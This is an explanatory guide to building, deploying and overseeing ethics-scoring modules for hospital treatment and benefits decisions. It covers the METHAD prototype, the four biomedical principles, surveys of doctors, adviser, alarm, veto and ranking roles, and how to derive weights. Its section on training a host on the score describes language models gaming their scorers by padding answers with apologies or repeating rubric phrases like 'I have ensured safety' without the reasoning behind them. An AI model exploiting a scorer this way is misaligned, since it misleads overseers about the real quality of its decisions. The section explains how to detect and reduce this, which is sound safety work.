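# Ethics-scoring modules in healthcare and public services: how to build, deploy and oversee them

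## What an ethics-scoring module is and how far its use has got

An ethics-scoring module is a separable component of an AI system that rates how ethically acceptable a proposed decision is, such as continuing a treatment, discharging a patient or stopping a benefit. Another system or a member of staff proposes the decision, and the module returns a graded judgment to a person or to the system that made the proposal. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to build moral considerations into machines. Most of the examples researchers have built come from medicine.

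### Two cases and the terms they need

An 81-year-old man with advanced lung disease is on a ventilator and cannot speak for himself. The hospital's treatment-planning software proposes another week of ventilation. A doctor enters the following into the ethics-scoring module: how likely ventilation is to help, how it would affect his life expectancy and quality of life, whether he can make decisions, and whether he left an advance directive (written instructions about future treatment) that covers the situation. His directive does, and it rules out long-term ventilation. The module returns 0.2 on a scale from 0, strongly against, to 1, strongly in favour. The hospital decided beforehand that any score under 0.4 counts as an objection, so an objection appears on the screen. The intensive-care consultant reads it, telephones the man's daughter and makes the decision.

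The patient and the cut-off are invented, but the inputs and the scale are based on METHAD, a prototype adviser that Meier, Hein and colleagues built and described in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). METHAD takes twenty inputs per case, which staff can enter alone or with the patient, and gives its recommendation as a number from 0 to 1. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the recommendation concerns starting, continuing or withdrawing a medical intervention, and the inputs include the patient's willingness to take risks and whether length or quality of life matters more to them.

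In an invented benefits case, a woman receives a disability benefit, and the agency's case-management system proposes stopping it because she missed two assessments. The module receives the proposed action and the reason for it, the dates and address on the letters sent to her, a note that she was in hospital on the day of one assessment, and her other income. It returns a score of 0.45. The agency sends every case scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 to a caseworker, so a caseworker phones her before any payment stops.

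| Term | Meaning | Hospital case | Benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host system | The AI system whose proposed decisions the module scores | Treatment-planning software | Case-management system |
| Score | The module's graded output | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Verdict | The result drawn from the score: approve, object, or refer to a person | Object | Refer |
| Threshold | The score at which the verdict changes | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.7 |
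| Label | The answer recorded as correct for a case used to train or test the module | An ethics committee's conclusion on an earlier ventilator case | A panel's conclusion on an earlier stoppage |
| Supplier | The organisation that makes the module | A software company or university group | The same |
| Deployer | The body that uses the module on real cases | The hospital | The agency |
| Reviewer | The person who considers the verdict and can depart from it | The consultant | The caseworker |

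Scores and verdicts are easily confused. The module produced the score of 0.2, and the hospital chose the threshold of 0.4 that turned it into an objection. With a threshold of 0.15, the man's score would have drawn no objection. Labels need similar care, because a label records what some person or committee judged to be right, and another committee might have judged differently.

### The four principles

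Every ethics score depends on a standard, and METHAD takes its standard from the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Respect for autonomy means taking the patient's preferences into account. Beneficence means serving the patient's welfare, which involves weighing benefits against risks. Non-maleficence means preventing harm, and justice means distributing resources fairly. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* gives similar short definitions. All four principles are prima facie, meaning that each one counts unless another outweighs it in the case at hand, and they have no fixed ranking. For the man on the ventilator, beneficence may favour another week of treatment if he has some chance of recovery, but respect for autonomy weighs heavily against it because of his directive.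 The discomfort of the treatment matters under non-maleficence, and the needs of the next patient waiting for the bed matter under justice.

The principles cover what a clinician should weigh but not how much weight each factor gets, so anyone who builds a module on them has to supply the weights. Meier and colleagues chose the four principles partly because the same factors apply to many types of case, which makes them easier to turn into machine-readable values. But they left justice out of their pilot, so a METHAD score for the ventilator case would take no account of the next patient. A consultant who did not know this could easily read 0.2 or 0.8 as a judgment on everything that matters.

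### How the parts fit together

García-Cuesta (2020), in *Artificial Intelligent Ethics in the Digital Era*, sketched the basic architecture as an engineering proposal. It has three parts, and a decision passes through them in order:

1. The controller, which is the part of the AI system that interacts with the outside world, draws up the actions open to it and sends them to a simulation module. For a self-driving car the options might be to turn left or right.
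2. The simulation module puts the options in context. It contains a replica of the controller, a model of the surrounding world with the ethical rules that hold there, and a model of the person or machine on the other side of the interaction, again with rules attached.
3. The ethical evaluation module checks the outcome against the rules and sends feedback to the controller, which then carries out the action.

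In the benefits case, the case-management system is the controller. It might offer three options: stop the payment, suspend it, or keep paying while someone contacts the woman. The middle step would estimate how each option affects her ability to pay her rent and the chance that the agency will have to reinstate her later. The last step would grade the options.

These steps have two weak points unrelated to ethics. The evaluation covers only the options the host system proposes, so if "phone her first" is not among them, it will not be scored. The evaluation also depends on the estimates it receives, so if the middle step gets her income wrong, even a sound set of rules will produce a bad score. METHAD avoids automated estimates because it has no simulation step or host system. A clinician judges how likely the treatment is to help and types in the answer, which moves the risk of error to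 the clinician.

García-Cuesta divides the rules into a general level and a domain-specific level because, he argues, most AI systems work in a single domain, such as detecting cancer in images. He also asks for a log of every decision, held by a trusted authority, for unannounced tests by certified bodies, and for protection against tampering, such as an intruder changing a rule against age discrimination into one that favours it. He reports no implementation or test. Unlike the two cases above, his evaluation module verifies that rules are satisfied instead of returning a grade, and it sends its feedback to the controller. Outside authorities can inspect the system and take remote control of it, but nobody reviews individual decisions before the controller acts, so a hospital or agency that wants such a review has to add it.

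### Scoring decisions, scoring systems and filtering text

The phrase "ethics score" is also used in two related kinds of work, and a buyer who confuses them with decision scoring may choose the wrong product.

One is the ethical assessment of a whole AI system. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* offers a decision algorithm for hospitals considering whether to adopt a new tool. Its worked case is Consent-GPT, a program that would talk patients through an operation in the weeks before surgery. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* applies the four principles to systems for image-based diagnosis as a class. Such assessments happen before adoption or at long intervals. They cannot settle whether a particular man should stay on a ventilator, and a system that does well in one can still make the wrong recommendation for him.

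The other is the filtering of harmful text. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026) describes a research system that grades the answers of medical AI against the nine ethical principles of the American Medical Association. Each answer receives a violation score from 0 to 9. A score of 6 or more forces a revision, and an answer counts as deployable only at 2 or below. The system grades a piece of writing, although its scores, thresholds and verdicts make it resemble an ethics-scoring module. A courteous, accurate, well-hedged paragraph that recommends another week of ventilation could score 0 for violations even though the patient had refused it, if the grader's input left out the refusal. High scores are bad on this scale but good on METHAD's, so any deployer who combines scores from different suppliers should first check which direction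 each scale runs.

### From moral agents to advisers

Machine ethics took shape as a research field in the mid-2000s. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents, and the field still uses the distinction. An implicit agent avoids unethical outcomes because its designers built in a safeguard. Examples are an infusion pump that cannot exceed a set dose and a benefits system that cannot stop a payment until fourteen days after a letter goes out. An explicit agent processes a situation in ethical terms and acts on the result. Moor's other two classes were machines whose work has ethical effects, intended or not, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will. An ethics-scoring module is meant to be explicit, at least in its processing, because it takes in the features of a case and weighs them.

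In the same year, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen published MedEthEx, the first attempt in clinical ethics. It advised on a single type of dilemma, in which a mentally competent patient refuses a treatment that would help and staff must either accept the refusal or challenge it. A later version added reminders to take medication. Meier and colleagues point out that real clinical dilemmas are far more varied, and often more controversial than a competent patient's right to refuse treatment, which the law already protects.

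Much of the early writing concerned artificial moral agents, machines that act on their own ethical judgment. Later work turned to advisers. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, define an artificial moral advisor as a system that supports a person's ethical reasoning without making the decision. They prefer advisers partly because, they argue, if nobody can write moral knowledge down as a closed set of rules without exceptions, full automation is the wrong goal and a procedure that people can inspect is a better one. They also cite a finding that people trust moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, especially when the advice is utilitarian (when it goes by the best overall result). Another criticism they cite is that most designs treat a person's values as fixed, although values shift with context.

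Whether a scoring module is an agent or an adviser depends on how its output is connected to decisions. If a score of 0.2 goes to a consultant who may disregard it, the module is an adviser. If the same score automatically cancels the ventilation order, the module and its host together act as a moral agent, even though the scorer's code is the same. García-Cuesta's sketch describes an agent, while METHAD is an adviser.

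### Use by late 2026

As of late 2026, no known published account describes a hospital using an ethics-scoring module in routine care. The known accounts cover prototypes, research tests and proposals.

The most systematic count is four years old. For *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 44 publications, one of which was based on empirical research. The publications discussed five tools. Only METHAD existed in concrete form, and only in hypothetical settings. The other four existed only on paper and had different purposes. Three would predict what a patient would want, and one would assess risk in choosing patients for major surgery. According to the review, MedEthEx never got past the testing stage.

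Language models have since made such tools much easier to build, and newer research systems have appeared, including the text grader described above. Kim and Ahn's adviser, published in September 2026, divides its reasoning among several language models. They ran four versions of it 500 times each, and the versions with several models scored higher for justifying their advice and for alignment with ethical norms. The system's own language models gave these scores, and no human ethicist graded the advice. Kim and Ahn call its value to human judgment a hypothesis still to be tested with users. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) proposes auditable ethical reasoning modules for clinical AI agents, along with regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for real-world trials) and explicit conditions for human override.

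Some informal use probably goes unreported. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, reports that ethicists worry clinicians will ask a general chatbot ethical questions instead of consulting the hospital's ethics service. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, says in the article that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the patient's chart. The article has no figures on how often this happens. A chatbot used this way is not an ethics-scoring module, because the hospital has set no threshold and appointed no reviewer.

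Other kinds of AI are already used in hospitals. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant in the patient-record system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and draft documents. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, a tool flags hospital patients who may need palliative care, and a member of the palliative team monitors its output in real time. *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a randomised trial in which timely referrals rose by 44%. Although the tool's work is closely related to the ethical questions of serious illness, it predicts need and does not judge whether a decision is acceptable.

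Hospitals can evidently get clinicians to use a machine's output. Ethics scoring faces a further obstacle because, as Benzinger and colleagues point out, specialists still dispute how to measure the quality of ethics support given by people. Without such a measure, it is hard to show that a machine does better. Researchers in the palliative-care trial could count referrals and readmissions, but ethics-scoring modules have no comparable outcome that everyone accepts.

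Professional bodies are also at an early stage. At the annual meeting of Germany's medical ethics committees in November 2026, participants agreed that AI can support the committees' reviews and administration, and that people must remain responsible for decisions (*Künstliche Intelligenz*, Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026). The committees have not yet written their guidelines. Helping with a committee's paperwork is related to scoring a decision about a patient, but it is a different use.

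We can say much less about benefits agencies. The review by Benzinger and colleagues covered only decisions with consequences for individual patients at the bedside, so an agency could have used such a module for years without appearing in it. The lack of a documented example is therefore weaker evidence of non-use in public services than in hospitals.

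## Deciding whether to use a module and what role to give it

There is no documented routine use of ethics-scoring modules, so hospitals and agencies cannot yet base this decision on how a module performed elsewhere. The available evidence is a large body of argument, one survey of doctors about a related tool, and research on what happens when AI systems learn from imperfect scores. It cannot show that a module improves decisions about patients or claimants, but it is enough to rule out some uses.

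### The published reasons

The fullest list of reasons is in the 2023 review by Benzinger and colleagues. It covers peer-reviewed articles in English or German about AI meant to make clinical decisions more ethical, and excludes tools for tasks such as reading scans. One author coded the full texts and took doubtful cases to the others. Of the 44 publications, 24 were articles and 20 were commentaries, and 42 had first authors in the United States or Europe. The review lists the arguments people have made but does not assess how sound they are, because ethicists have no agreed way of grading them.

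| Principle | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Better predictions of what an incapacitated patient would want, above all without an advance directive | Statistics about similar people stand in for the person; preferences may be too unstable to predict |
| Beneficence | Reliable information for relatives and staff; help in small hospitals and primary care; savings in money and time | Unreliable in individual cases; weak grasp of context; no empathy |
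| Non-maleficence | Less strain on relatives who have to decide | More strain when the machine disagrees with them; staff get less practice with hard cases |
| Justice | Less bias, for example in choosing patients for major surgery | Training data carry existing biases; hospitals or insurers could tilt results towards their budgets |

Arguments about autonomy were by far the most common, and most of them concern tools that predict what a patient would choose, which is a hard question of fact. An ethics-scoring module takes the patient's preference as an input, so the best-developed argument for AI in clinical ethics supports a different product. The arguments about availability and staff time apply more directly to a module. Most of the arguments about justice were against using AI. Few authors discussed whether people could understand the results, and almost none discussed how staff would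 work with the AI, although both topics are central to the debate about ordinary clinical decision support.

### What doctors expect

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), because doctors in these specialties often treat people who cannot decide for themselves. The doctors read a description of a hospital program that predicts such a patient's treatment preferences from the medical record, then rated a series of statements and listed the opportunities and risks they saw.

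Of the 394 who gave substantial written answers, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity or less bias. However, 146 feared that decisions would lose their humanity, 55 feared that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on the program too much, and 46 feared wrong predictions. Three saw no risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities. More than 70% of the sample fully agreed that they would want to retrace how the program reached its result. One doctor warned of discrimination against disabled people, since many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, though those who have one often find that they can live well with it.

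The researchers recruited online and suspect that their respondents were more comfortable with technology than most doctors, which makes the respondents' caution more striking. But the questions were about predicting patients' preferences. A doctor who dislikes a machine guessing what a patient wants might object even more to one that judges the treatment decision, or might find it less intrusive, and the survey does not show which.

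The same doctors had a more favorable view of ethics services run by people. About 82% had access to one, and 59% of those had used it. Among the doctors without access, 92% wanted it.

### The case for using one

Those last figures suggest that a module would be most useful where people can't get ethics advice any other way. A doctor on a night shift in a small hospital with no ethics service may have to choose between a machine's advice and none. Several survey answers mentioned the need for speed, including one about borderline cases in which nobody can wait for an ethics consultation. For benefits agencies, the problem is volume. If an agency's case-management system proposes stopping thousands of payments a week, no committee could read every proposal, but a module could grade them all before the payments stop.

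The other main reason to use a module is consistency. Two caseworkers may treat the same missed assessment differently, and one caseworker may treat it differently from one day to the next. A module with fixed rules gives identical inputs the same score every time. Its rules are also written down, so a claimant's adviser or a patients' group can challenge them more easily than a consultant's habits. Consistency is less certain with a module built on a language model. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) audits differences between models, and a deployer whose supplier changes the underlying model should check whether the verdicts have changed too.

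The doctors without an ethics service wanted people to talk to, which weakens the case for a module. A module might be better than nothing for them, but a regional on-call ethicist might be better than a module, and a hospital should find out what that would cost before it buys software.

### Objections and replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the broadest objection. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they examine the reasons machine ethicists had given for building moral machines and reject all of them. They argue that a machine in a hospital needs to be safe, and that engineers make machines safe with sensors, guards and limits on where they operate. They also argue that calling a machine moral adds nothing to its safety and encourages people to trust it as they would trust a person. They propose a moratorium on the sale of robots claimed to have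 ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan argue in *Making Moral Machines* that safety is not enough in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with a different value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. These situations require a moral judgment, which they would leave to a machine where handing it to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car about to crash. Few decisions on a ward or in a benefits office have to be made in under a second, so their argument justifies much less automation there than on the road.

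The original objection also doesn't apply equally to every module. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to machines that reason morally without real-time human input. They accept Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, because the operator still decides. A module that only advises a consultant also leaves the decision to a person. But Corti estimates a medical fact, whereas a score of 0.2 for continued ventilation is itself a moral judgment, so the worry about misplaced trust remains. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a joint reply by machine ethicists, one contributor calls the critics' idea of a moral agent too narrow. He argues that a machine's "moral reasoning" need only mean selecting between options within constraints that people regard as moral. That defends the research, but a busy doctor who sees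 "ethics score" on a screen will not have that definition in mind. Suppliers could avoid much of the problem by naming the product after what it checks, such as agreement with the hospital's end-of-life policy.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also criticize the argument from consistency. They argue that making the same choice every time is a public good only if we already know which choice is right. Formosa and Ryan reply that people make decisions every day despite moral disagreement, and that medicine has broad, if incomplete, agreement on its principles. Both points are fair, but a mistaken weight in a module affects every patient it scores, and in the same direction, whereas a consultant's mistaken view of quality of life affects only her own patients.

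People who hand moral work to machines may also get worse at it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued this, and the same concern appears in several publications in the review. Formosa and Ryan accept the risk but think it depends on how much work people hand over. They add that people can keep practising in their relationships, through literature and even in video games. Such practice is not a convincing substitute for a junior doctor, who learns to talk to a frightened family by doing it. No study cited in this debate has measured a loss of skill among users of an ethics module, so a deployer has to treat it as a plausible harm of unknown size. The loss would be smallest where staff still work through each hard case themselves and largest where the module clears most cases without them.

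Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, asks who is entitled to decide. He starts from Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas's theory of discourse ethics, which holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects approves it, or could approve it, in free discussion among equals. Under this theory, experts cannot replace that discussion with their own calculations. Lozano also takes a distinction from a review by Franziska Poszler and Benjamin Lange. Process-oriented systems help people reason by offering information and analysis, while outcome-oriented systems direct people to a result that somebody has fixed in advance. A module that shows only a score, such as 0.2, is near the outcome-oriented extreme.

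Lozano wants decision-support tools that support dialogue, and he favours a procedure in which human experts score invented scenarios, discuss them together and train a system on the results. But the man on the ventilator cannot join any discussion, and his daughter may not answer the phone at three in the morning. The words "could approve" can still apply to him, but then somebody has to guess what he would have accepted, and a module is one more way of guessing. One of Lozano's own examples is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because it has self-driving cars making life-and-death decisions during accidents, when nobody can discuss anything.

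A hospital can still do much of what he asks. Patients and relatives can help choose the factors and weights before the module scores anyone. At the bedside, the module can list the considerations that staff should discuss with the daughter, and show the score second or leave it out. Lozano reports no trial of such a tool. One doctor in the German survey described a practice that an automated procedure might displace, in which the treatment team and relatives stop, set aside time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it.

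### Adviser, alarm, veto or ranking

How serious the objections are depends on how the module's score is used. When the module is used as an adviser, it shows its score to someone who would make the decision anyway, such as a hospital consultant. This role is the easiest to defend because the consultant knows things about the patient that nobody entered and can disregard the score. It fails if she ignores every score, since the hospital then gains nothing from the module, or if she follows every score, since the scores then determine her decisions without anyone having authorised this.

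An alarm alerts reviewers only when the score falls below a threshold, which saves them time. Suppose the benefits agency proposes 1,000 stoppages a week, of which 20 are wrong. A module that catches 16 of the 20 and mistakenly flags a tenth of the other 980 will send caseworkers 114 cases. Of these, 98 will be false alarms, so caseworkers may well start to dismiss the alerts. The four wrong stoppages the module misses are a worse problem, because nobody looks at them and everyone takes the lack of an alert as approval.

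A veto blocks the action, so it offers protection when nobody is watching or when a tired reviewer would let a bad decision through. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show how it can fail with the example of a car that will not start if its breathalyser detects alcohol. A woman who has been drinking at home tries to drive away from a violent partner, and the lock traps her. Formosa and Ryan respond that a machine able to weigh the circumstances would do better than a simple lock. It might, but only if it had information about the violence, which a breathalyser cannot detect.

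Blocking an action also has consequences. If the agency's module vetoes a stoppage, the woman keeps her benefit until a caseworker looks at the case, and an error costs a few weeks' money. If the hospital's module vetoes the withdrawal of ventilation, the man keeps receiving treatment that his directive rules out. A deployer should therefore allow a veto only when delaying the action does little harm, and should give a named person the power to lift it.

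When the score feeds a ranking, the host system lists several options, or several people, from highest score to lowest. Ranking options can be useful because it makes the agency consider a phone call alongside a stoppage. Ranking people for beds or for a limited hardship fund requires a standard of justice, which METHAD's pilot left out. In both uses, the difference between scores of 0.61 and 0.60 may decide the outcome even though it is meaningless. The top option may also still be a poor one.

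Ranking can also favour drafts that the module overrates, which is a less obvious weakness. Suppose a module gives too much credit to proposals containing the phrase "all circumstances considered". The host drafts three options for the woman who missed her assessments. Phoning her first deserves 0.80 and suspending the payment deserves 0.55, and the module scores both correctly. Stopping the payment deserves 0.30, but that draft contains the phrase, so it scores 0.85 and comes top. The more drafts the host produces, the more likely it is that one will trigger the error and rank first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats such selection as a form of reward hacking, which means gaining a higher score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The paper includes changes to standing prompts as well. Agency staff could do something similar by hand if they kept rewording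 their case-summary template until the objections stopped.

### Training the host on the score

The fifth role is to use the score as a training signal. The host proposes a decision, the module scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the host so that high-scoring proposals become more likely. The attraction is that after thousands of rounds, the host should propose better decisions without anyone having to correct it. The evidence on how this goes wrong comes from training language models to write better answers, not from clinical or benefits decisions, but the mechanism is the same wherever the scorer is imperfect.

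*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score that a language-model judge gives as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in the judge's scores tends to cancel out over many rounds, but bias persists because the judge favours the same features each time, such as length or flattery. Early in training, giving better answers may be the easiest way to raise the score. Once those gains run out, exploiting the bias is often easier, and the score can then rise while true quality stands still or falls. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation.

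*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports early experiments that used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human judges, so the researchers could track true quality while a weaker scorer steered the training. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, then declined. This distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's outputs have changed. The 2022 experiments also covered picking the best-scoring of several outputs, which is what a ranking does. The researchers could predict the gold score's peak from the size of the weaker scorer. A hospital could not make that prediction, because ethics has no gold scorer, only labels on which committees may disagree.

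Two papers describe models exploiting their scorers in practice. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a scorer had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies, and the model in training produced more and more such answers until the training collapsed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat the wording of the criteria, such as "I have ensured safety", but skip the reasoning those words should reflect. A treatment-planning system trained this way might add "the patient's wishes have been respected" to every proposal, including one that overrides the patient's directive.

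Researchers detect the problem by adding a scorer that was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model against one grader and had three stronger models from different families regrade the same answers, counting a criterion as met only when all three agreed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 training steps. The warning sign is that the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, a pattern that a constant bias in either judge could not produce. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

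Two methods aim to reduce the exploitation of a scorer, though neither makes the scorer right about ethics. Rubric Dropout hides a random part of the criteria at each step so that the model never trains against the same list twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training begins.

For a deployer, the most important consequence of training a host on a module's scores is that the module can no longer serve as an independent adviser, alarm or veto for that host. The training selects for high scores, so they become weak evidence that the host's proposals are good. Buyers should ask the supplier whether the host has trained on the module or a closely related one. If it has, they need a different scorer and fresh human judgments to check it.

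### A go or no-go test

An organisation can use these arguments to reach a decision by answering five questions in order. Nobody has validated the questions as a set, so they are best used to find reasons not to go ahead.

If the law already settles the matter, staff should follow the law, and a score only adds confusion. If it does not, the organisation needs a standard that the people concerned broadly accept, because otherwise the supplier's preferences will become the standard. Staff must also be able to enter the facts that decide the case. The module's role depends mostly on the last two questions, which are whether the decision can be reversed and whether a person is available in time. If the organisation cannot undo a decision, a module may delay it but should never trigger it. If nobody can review the case in time, the safest course is usually whatever keeps the most options open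 until somebody can.

| Question | Competent patient refuses treatment | Discretionary hardship payment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law already settle it? | Yes, in general: a competent adult may refuse | No: the rules set limits and leave the award to the agency |
| Is there an accepted standard? | The question does not arise | Yes, if the agency has guidance that staff and claimants' groups accept |
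| Can staff enter the relevant facts? | Not fully: judging competence takes a conversation | Mostly: income, arrears and dependants are easy, but fear of a violent partner is easy to miss |
| Can the organisation undo the decision? | Often not | It can reverse a refusal, but not an eviction that followed |
| Is a person available in time? | Yes, the treating doctor | Usually, a caseworker |
| Result | No-go | Go to testing, as an adviser or as an alarm on refusals |

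The refusal case needs some defence, since it was the subject of MedEthEx and Formosa and Ryan use refusals of medicine to show why machines need moral judgment. Suppose a competent woman declines an amputation that would probably save her life, and the module scores accepting her decision at 0.3. That number doesn't help her doctors. She is entitled to refuse, and a low score could only encourage them to put pressure on her. They need to establish whether she understands her situation and is deciding freely, and they do that by talking to her. The law may leave open a smaller question, whether a reminder device should ask again or tell a nurse after a patient skips a tablet. A module could have a role there, provided that forcing the tablet on the patient is never the answer.

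If the agency gives the hardship payment to someone who could have managed without it, it loses a modest sum, but someone it wrongly refuses may lose her home before an appeal succeeds. The alarm should therefore be used on proposed refusals, and a low score should send the case to a caseworker before the refusal goes out. A high score should not authorise a refusal without a caseworker's review. If the fund is nearly empty, the agency will be tempted to rank applicants by score instead. Ranking is a different use that needs a standard for comparing applicants' needs, so the agency should go through the questions again before trying it.

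### Ethics review by people

An organisation that decides not to use a module can still have people examine the ethics of what it does. The UK Ministry of Justice's *How to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) describes a review that its designers adapted from a Spotify tool. A digital team works through lists of physical, emotional and societal harms. For each harm, it writes down how its service could cause it, scores how likely that is and how much it would matter, derives an overall risk score and notes what to do next. The designers changed the scoring to prevent neutral results. Teams can run the review once in each phase of a project.

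Like other assessments of a whole system, the review could not reveal that one woman was in hospital on the day of her assessment. But it could lead a benefits team to ask whether missed assessments should stop payments at all, a question that would never come up if the team only used a module to grade one stoppage at a time. The review costs little, and the people who give the scores have to explain them to colleagues in the same room. However, the team is judging its own work, and to come closer to Lozano's standard it would have to invite people who depend on the service. The ministry reports that several of its teams tried the review and found it useful for spotting risks and guiding design, but it gives no figures on harms avoided.

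An agency considering a module can review the module itself in this way before buying it. If the list of harms included "someone loses income because of an error", the team would quickly find the four wrong stoppages a week that the alarm misses.

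## Choosing the ethical standard and whose judgments it follows

A score of 0.2 for another week of ventilation is right or wrong only relative to a standard. If the hospital's standard is its ethics committee's past decisions, the score is wrong when the committee would have approved the extra week, but the same score may be right if the standard is the patient's own values. A supplier that claims 90% accuracy usually means that its module agreed with 90% of the labels in a test, so a buyer needs to know who wrote the labels and why anyone should follow them.

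The buyer cannot rely on moral philosophy to choose an ethical standard. Meier and colleagues point out that centuries of debate have not settled whether to judge an action by its results, the rules it follows or breaks, or the character of the person acting. Clinical ethicists could not wait for an answer, so they adopted more practical methods, such as the four principles and casuistry (reasoning from earlier cases), but these do not specify how much weight to give each consideration.

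### Where a standard can come from

| Source | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Limits that no score may override, such as a binding refusal of treatment | A choice between two lawful options |
| Professional codes | Duties that members owe to patients, such as honesty | A way of sharing organs or money among people who had no part in writing the code |
| Ethics-committee decisions | Labels for cases like those the committee heard | Labels for routine cases, or for a community with different values |
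| Public surveys | A claim that a rule has wide support | A claim that the rule is right, or fair to a minority |
| Deliberation with those affected | A claim that people who live with the rule accept the reasons for it | A claim to speak for people who could not take part |

The law often permits more than one choice. For example, an agency may be allowed either to stop the payments of a woman who missed two assessments or to phone her first. Ethics committees can give more specific guidance because their members hear about real patients. But staff refer the cases they find difficult, so a committee's files contain few ordinary ones. When the files record a conclusion without reasons, builders have only the outcome to copy.

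Survey answers depend on the respondent's own situation. Meier and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most people wanted driverless cars to minimise total casualties but preferred their own car to protect its passengers. A panel of healthy volunteers could likewise produce consistent labels that are wrong about disabled patients, for the reason a doctor in the German survey gave. The same worry applies to Delphi, a language model trained on the moral judgments of crowd workers.

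Deliberation has the best claim to legitimacy, but it takes time. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about the development of a kidney-matching algorithm in the United States. Public participation uncovered flaws that the developers had missed, but it took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

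A deployer will probably need several of these sources: the law to set limits, deliberation to choose the factors and their weights, a committee to assign labels, and perhaps a survey to check whether the wider public would object.

### Turning survey answers into weights

The most complete example of building a standard from a survey comes from kidney exchange, where patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Sometimes several sets would help equally many patients, and the software has to choose among them. Committees often set the weights that guide these choices, using methods that outsiders find hard to follow.

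In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to derive the weights openly. They asked 100 paid online workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped less popular ones, such as having dependants.

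A new group of 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers fitted the 8,092 answers to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p so that:

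chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no other illness | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no other illness | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no other illness | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no other illness | 0.011 |
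| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By these scores, a random respondent has an 81% chance (1.000 / 1.236) of choosing the top patient over the next one down. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make the top patient's life four times as important. The model measures how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly.

The researchers also fitted a simpler version in which age, drinking and cancer each contribute separately. In such a model, the score for a patient with two drawbacks should equal the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The printed figures fail this check, but swapping three pairs of neighbouring rows makes them pass, and the order of the profiles then matches the table above. A buyer should run similar checks on any supplier's weights, since a swapped row can change which patient comes first.

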